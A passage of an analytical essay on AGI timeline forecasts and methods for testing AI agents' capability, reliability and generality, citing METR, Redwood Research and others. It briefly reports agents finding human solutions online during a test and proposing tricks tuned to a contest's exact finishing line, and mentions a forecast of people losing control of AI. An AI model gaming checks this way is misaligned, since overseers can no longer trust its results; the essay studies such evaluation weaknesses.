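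Trends can still mislead when they average over very different tasks. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research, lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast. In 2026, he shortened his timelines. He had expected agents' time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

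People who reacted to a single impressive product updated sooner. Karpathy noticed in December that coding agents had improved, months before the AI Futures Project changed its dates. But one product doesn't show how fast AI is improving, so it can't support a date for AGI, and METR's first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge the help they get from AI. Kokotajlo's reaction to Opus 4.6 has the same weakness. He may have been right to lower his requirement to one year, but nothing he had measured implied one year instead of two.

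Evidence about bottlenecks should be the most useful kind because the disagreements are mostly about bottlenecks, but it has also been the least stable. The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in December 2025 largely because it expected AI to speed up research less, then shortened them in November 2026 because METR reported that AI was speeding up research a lot. Earlier in 2026, Second Thoughts had pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. By November, the project judged the AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. The estimates probably changed this much both because AI's contribution grew extremely fast and because nobody can yet measure it well.

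In 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that his later date looked more accurate. Three months later he expected AI to replace researchers as well as programmers in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

Most forecasters in a wider group expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Advances the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. This gives some support to the shorter timelines, but anyone who predicts rapid progress will look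 accurate during a period of rapid progress, and these 18 months can't show whether Erdil's date of 2040 is right.

The November revisions also shouldn't count as several independent forecasts, because Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's review. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in that review. If that evidence is weaker than METR thought, both forecasts lose support.

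### Will institutions or automated research set the pace?

Even with a correct date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, forecasters wouldn't know when AI will change medicine or law. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. The argument develops one from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

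Medicine is their main example. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to a month, patients would still wait just over eight years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, rather than treating the delay as a reason to dismiss AI. People would have to decide to make either change, however capable the AI that proposed it.

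People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that automated research could overcome such limits. Kokotajlo told Patel that the weaknesses of today's AI, such as its need for huge amounts of data, would probably disappear soon after AI took over AI research. Much of the difficulty of adopting AI comes from those weaknesses. A firm has to reorganise its work around an agent that forgets instructions and needs checking, but it could give an ordinary job to an AI that learned like an excellent new employee.

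Patel thinks enough of AI research is measurable for AI to master it as it did mathematics, while Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They cite the agents whose research papers human experts rejected. Their evidence is a serious objection to the claim that AI can replace researchers today, but a weaker one to a forecast for late 2027, since newer models may do better.

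They also disagree about what slow institutions can delay. An AI company doesn't need permission from a hospital or a court to let agents run its experiments, so slow institutions are a poor reason to expect a late Superhuman AI Researcher. Limits on chips and on how fast experiments can run are better reasons. Kapoor and colleagues have stronger evidence that institutions slow AI's effects outside the AI companies. Coding agents have increased the number of software releases far less than the number of lines of code, even though software firms can change how they work more easily than hospitals can.

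That evidence comes from agents whose work people still need to review, but the reply is about AI that wouldn't need that review. Someone could accept the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect drug trials to take years in the 2030s. The main disagreement is whether AI far better than any expert would still depend on the cooperation of the people who run companies, hospitals and governments. Kapoor and colleagues think reformed institutions can shape how AI spreads, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of it within a few years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

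## How to test capability, reliability and generality separately

Forecasters often look at the same test results and predict very different dates for AGI, partly because most tests measure only one of three things: whether an agent can do a task at all, whether it does the task dependably, or whether it could also do very different tasks.

### What to report

Suppose a company claims that its agent can prepare tax returns for small firms. To show capability, the company needs one correct return, produced within a stated budget. Incapability is harder to show, because an agent that never gets a return right may have had too small a budget or been given a faulty task. El Filali and Bedar mention instructions that don't say where to save a file, although the grading program requires it to be in a particular place.

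To show reliability, the company should run the agent several times on each of many returns and report how many returns it got right every time (pass^k). Clients should word the requests themselves. The company should also sort the failures by severity, because a missed $20 deduction otherwise counts the same as an invented $20,000 expense, which could get the client prosecuted.

A claim of generality should be tested on unfamiliar tasks from many fields, such as planning deliveries or editing a radio programme. The model and scaffold should stay the same throughout, so that developers can't tailor the scaffold to each field. The company should publish a score for each field, because an average can hide poor results in some of them. An agent that scores 95% in two fields and 20% in three others averages 50%, the same as an agent that scores 50% in all five.

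Evaluating any of the three claims also requires the number of attempts, a record of human interventions and the total cost. One correct return might be the agent's first attempt, costing $50, or its only success in 400 attempts costing $20,000 in total.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent succeeds in all of *n* runs, the lowest true success rate *r* that is still reasonably compatible with the result comes from

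*r*^*n* = 0.05

An agent with a 55% success rate would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. Five successes in five runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate exceeds 55%. Higher rates take many more runs:

| Success rate to show | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 runs if the agent never fails, but 473 if it fails once. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, so testers should plan for more. Distinguishing an agent with an 80% success rate from one with an 85% rate takes roughly 900 runs of each.

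These figures assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task often aren't independent. Suppose an agent succeeds in all 300 runs of a test with 60 tasks and five attempts at each. If the attempts at any one task always succeed or fail together, the test gives only 60 independent results, which support a claim of about 95% reliability on tasks of that kind, not 99%.

Long tasks make large samples unaffordable. Repeating the $20,000 C compiler project 299 times would cost about $6 million. *Transect* (2026) warns that evaluators can afford so few repetitions of long agent runs that chance can skew the final scores. For long tasks, records of ordinary use may be the only realistic source of enough runs, provided somebody checks the results.

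### Whether work that passes the tests is good enough

More runs don't help if the test accepts bad work. METR has studied whether code that passes automatic tests is also good enough to merge into a software project.

In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that 38% of the agent's attempts passed tests it hadn't seen. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none fit to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each on average. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task in the study.

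Four is a tiny sample. Even if 53% of the agent's test-passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would have a 5% chance of including none of them. The reviewers also didn't work on the projects.

METR fixed both weaknesses in its March 2026 study, which found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The study covered five models and 95 issues from three projects, and four active maintainers reviewed the changes. To allow for the reviewers' strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by the 68% rate for human-written changes, so a model with a 34% merge rate got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests.

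The 68% comes from only 47 human-written changes, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%. That would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%, and METR's published ranges don't include this uncertainty. The jobs were also small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the August study. This difference may help explain why the earlier results were worse.

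It isn't clear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is closing. Merge rates rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only the leading models, the difference was much smaller and could have been chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, so at least some of the problem seems fixable.

In June 2026 Cognition, the maker of Devin, published a benchmark called FrontierCode that scores agents on whether maintainers would merge their work. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped set the standards. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored about 13% on the hardest subset. Hyrax's headline figure, that 86.6% of AI changes fail, applies only to this subset, and much stronger models have come out since.

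### Studying a few long tasks closely

Kapoor and colleagues call studies like their App Store experiment "open-world evaluations." In these studies, people may step in to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

People intervened five times in the experiment, but Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of those interventions, which a benchmark might have counted as failures by the agent. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval was a weak test of quality. More impressively, the logs show that while waiting for Apple's decision, the agent reorganised its own work without prompting and cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

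Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers say in advance what a success would show, publish the logs, and have a second agent watch for problems during the run. They also recommend rehearsals, and ran two that stopped before the app was submitted to Apple. Rehearsals catch faults in the setup, but researchers should report them as attempts, because otherwise they could rehearse until the agent succeeded and present that result as its first try.

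This method can reveal new capabilities early but is poor for almost everything else. One success in one run shows only that the true success rate probably exceeds 5%. Differences between two models could easily be due to luck, and a later run may be easier because the agent can find accounts of the earlier one online. The logs can also be too long for anyone to be sure they have found every fault. Apple's reviewers never raised a serious objection, so the study couldn't show how the agent would have handled one.

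### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR (2026) tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in about two years. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% reduction cost roughly $2,500 of human labour. It then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each model.

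Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. After spending that much, it had made training about 1.3% faster, a gain that would also have cost $3,300 in human labour. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Buying a second run wouldn't necessarily double an agent's gain, because the agent might find the same improvements again.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the ideas from the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them, but those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected ideas were tricks that depended on the exact finishing line.

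This method gives more information per run than a pass or a fail, but the result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Raising that estimate from $1,000 to $10,000 per 1% improvement raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, from $120 to $14,400. METR's estimate also leaves out much of the time that contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas.

The method also works only for problems with a numerical goal and fairly steady progress. One run per model can't measure reliability. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If future agents never fall behind people as budgets grow, they will have no expenditure horizon. On a problem like this one, that would be important evidence that AI can do the research by itself.

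### Private and newly made tests

An agent can pass a public test because it has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI, and the original fixes are public. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February that such contamination and faults in the tests now limit what the benchmark can show about leading models. In its August 2025 study, METR had to discard some attempts because the agent had found the human solution online.

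Hiding a test's answers doesn't always prevent inflated scores. *How to game the METR plot* argues that companies could raise their models' time horizons, even by accident, because the topics of METR's tasks were public. It adds that much of the discussion in 2025 depended on just 14 tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its games private for this reason. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. Researchers found the faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because those tasks were public. Testing a company's model also usually means sending the tasks to the company's computers, so testers have to trust the company not to keep them.

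Testers can instead make new tasks for each round. A program can generate thousands of puzzles with little effort, but companies can train on similar puzzles, as they may have done for ARC-AGI. Unsolved mathematical problems have no published solution to leak, but each stops being a clean test once someone solves it. Testers would need to give every model the same problems at about the same time, since next year's problems may be harder or easier.

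### Rising costs and the lack of a unit

Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. El Filali and Bedar pass on advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 met this standard in March 2026, and a model scored 100% eight months later.

Harder replacements cost more, mainly because the tasks are longer. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what people would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. At $150 an hour, a person would cost $4,050 for a task at the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported, and an agent would cost about $120. Running the agent 299 times on one such task would cost around $36,000, and doing the same for 50 tasks would cost around $1.8 million. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year and the share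 stays at 3%, the cost of testing agents at their limits will also grow tenfold a year.

More fundamentally, ability has no natural unit. A gain of a few points near the top of a benchmark can remove a much larger share of failures than the same gain lower down. Hours and dollars don't solve this, because they measure how much work a task is for people rather than how hard it is for AI.

Testers can still show that one model is better than another at some kind of task. Claims that a model is "twice as capable", or that progress is accelerating, depend much more on the choice of scale. For example, METR's review of Anthropic includes an index of benchmark scores, and combining the same scores differently could make the acceleration look larger or smaller.

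### What the main tests measure

None of the tests in the table measures all three qualities well.

| Test | Capability | Reliability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, for small bug fixes | Only with repeated runs | No, twelve Python projects |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, by length of task | Partly, through the 80% horizon | No, mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
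| τ-bench | Yes, for customer service | Yes, through pass^k | No |
| GAIA | Yes, for assistant tasks | Only with repeated runs | Partly, but answers are online |
| Ranked list of open mathematical problems | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's record of delegated tasks | Yes, for its own research | Partly, from real use but without repeats | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes, for freelance projects | No | Partly, 23 kinds of remote work |
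| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, for short games | No | Partly, unfamiliar tasks but only games |
| Ten-part scale by Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for mental abilities | No | Yes, across those abilities but not across jobs |
| Open-world evaluations | Yes, with close study | No | Only with many different tasks |
| Expenditure horizon | Yes, including cost | No | No, one problem so far |

Anyone watching a new demonstration can ask:

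- What exactly did the agent have to do, and who decided that it had succeeded?
- How many attempts did it make, including rehearsals, and what happened in the others?
- What did people do before, during and after the run?
- What did all the attempts cost, and what would a person have charged?
- Does the agent still succeed when strangers word the request and supply the files?
- What was the worst result of a failure?
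- Could the model have trained on similar tasks or found the solution online?
- What else can the same model do in the same scaffold?
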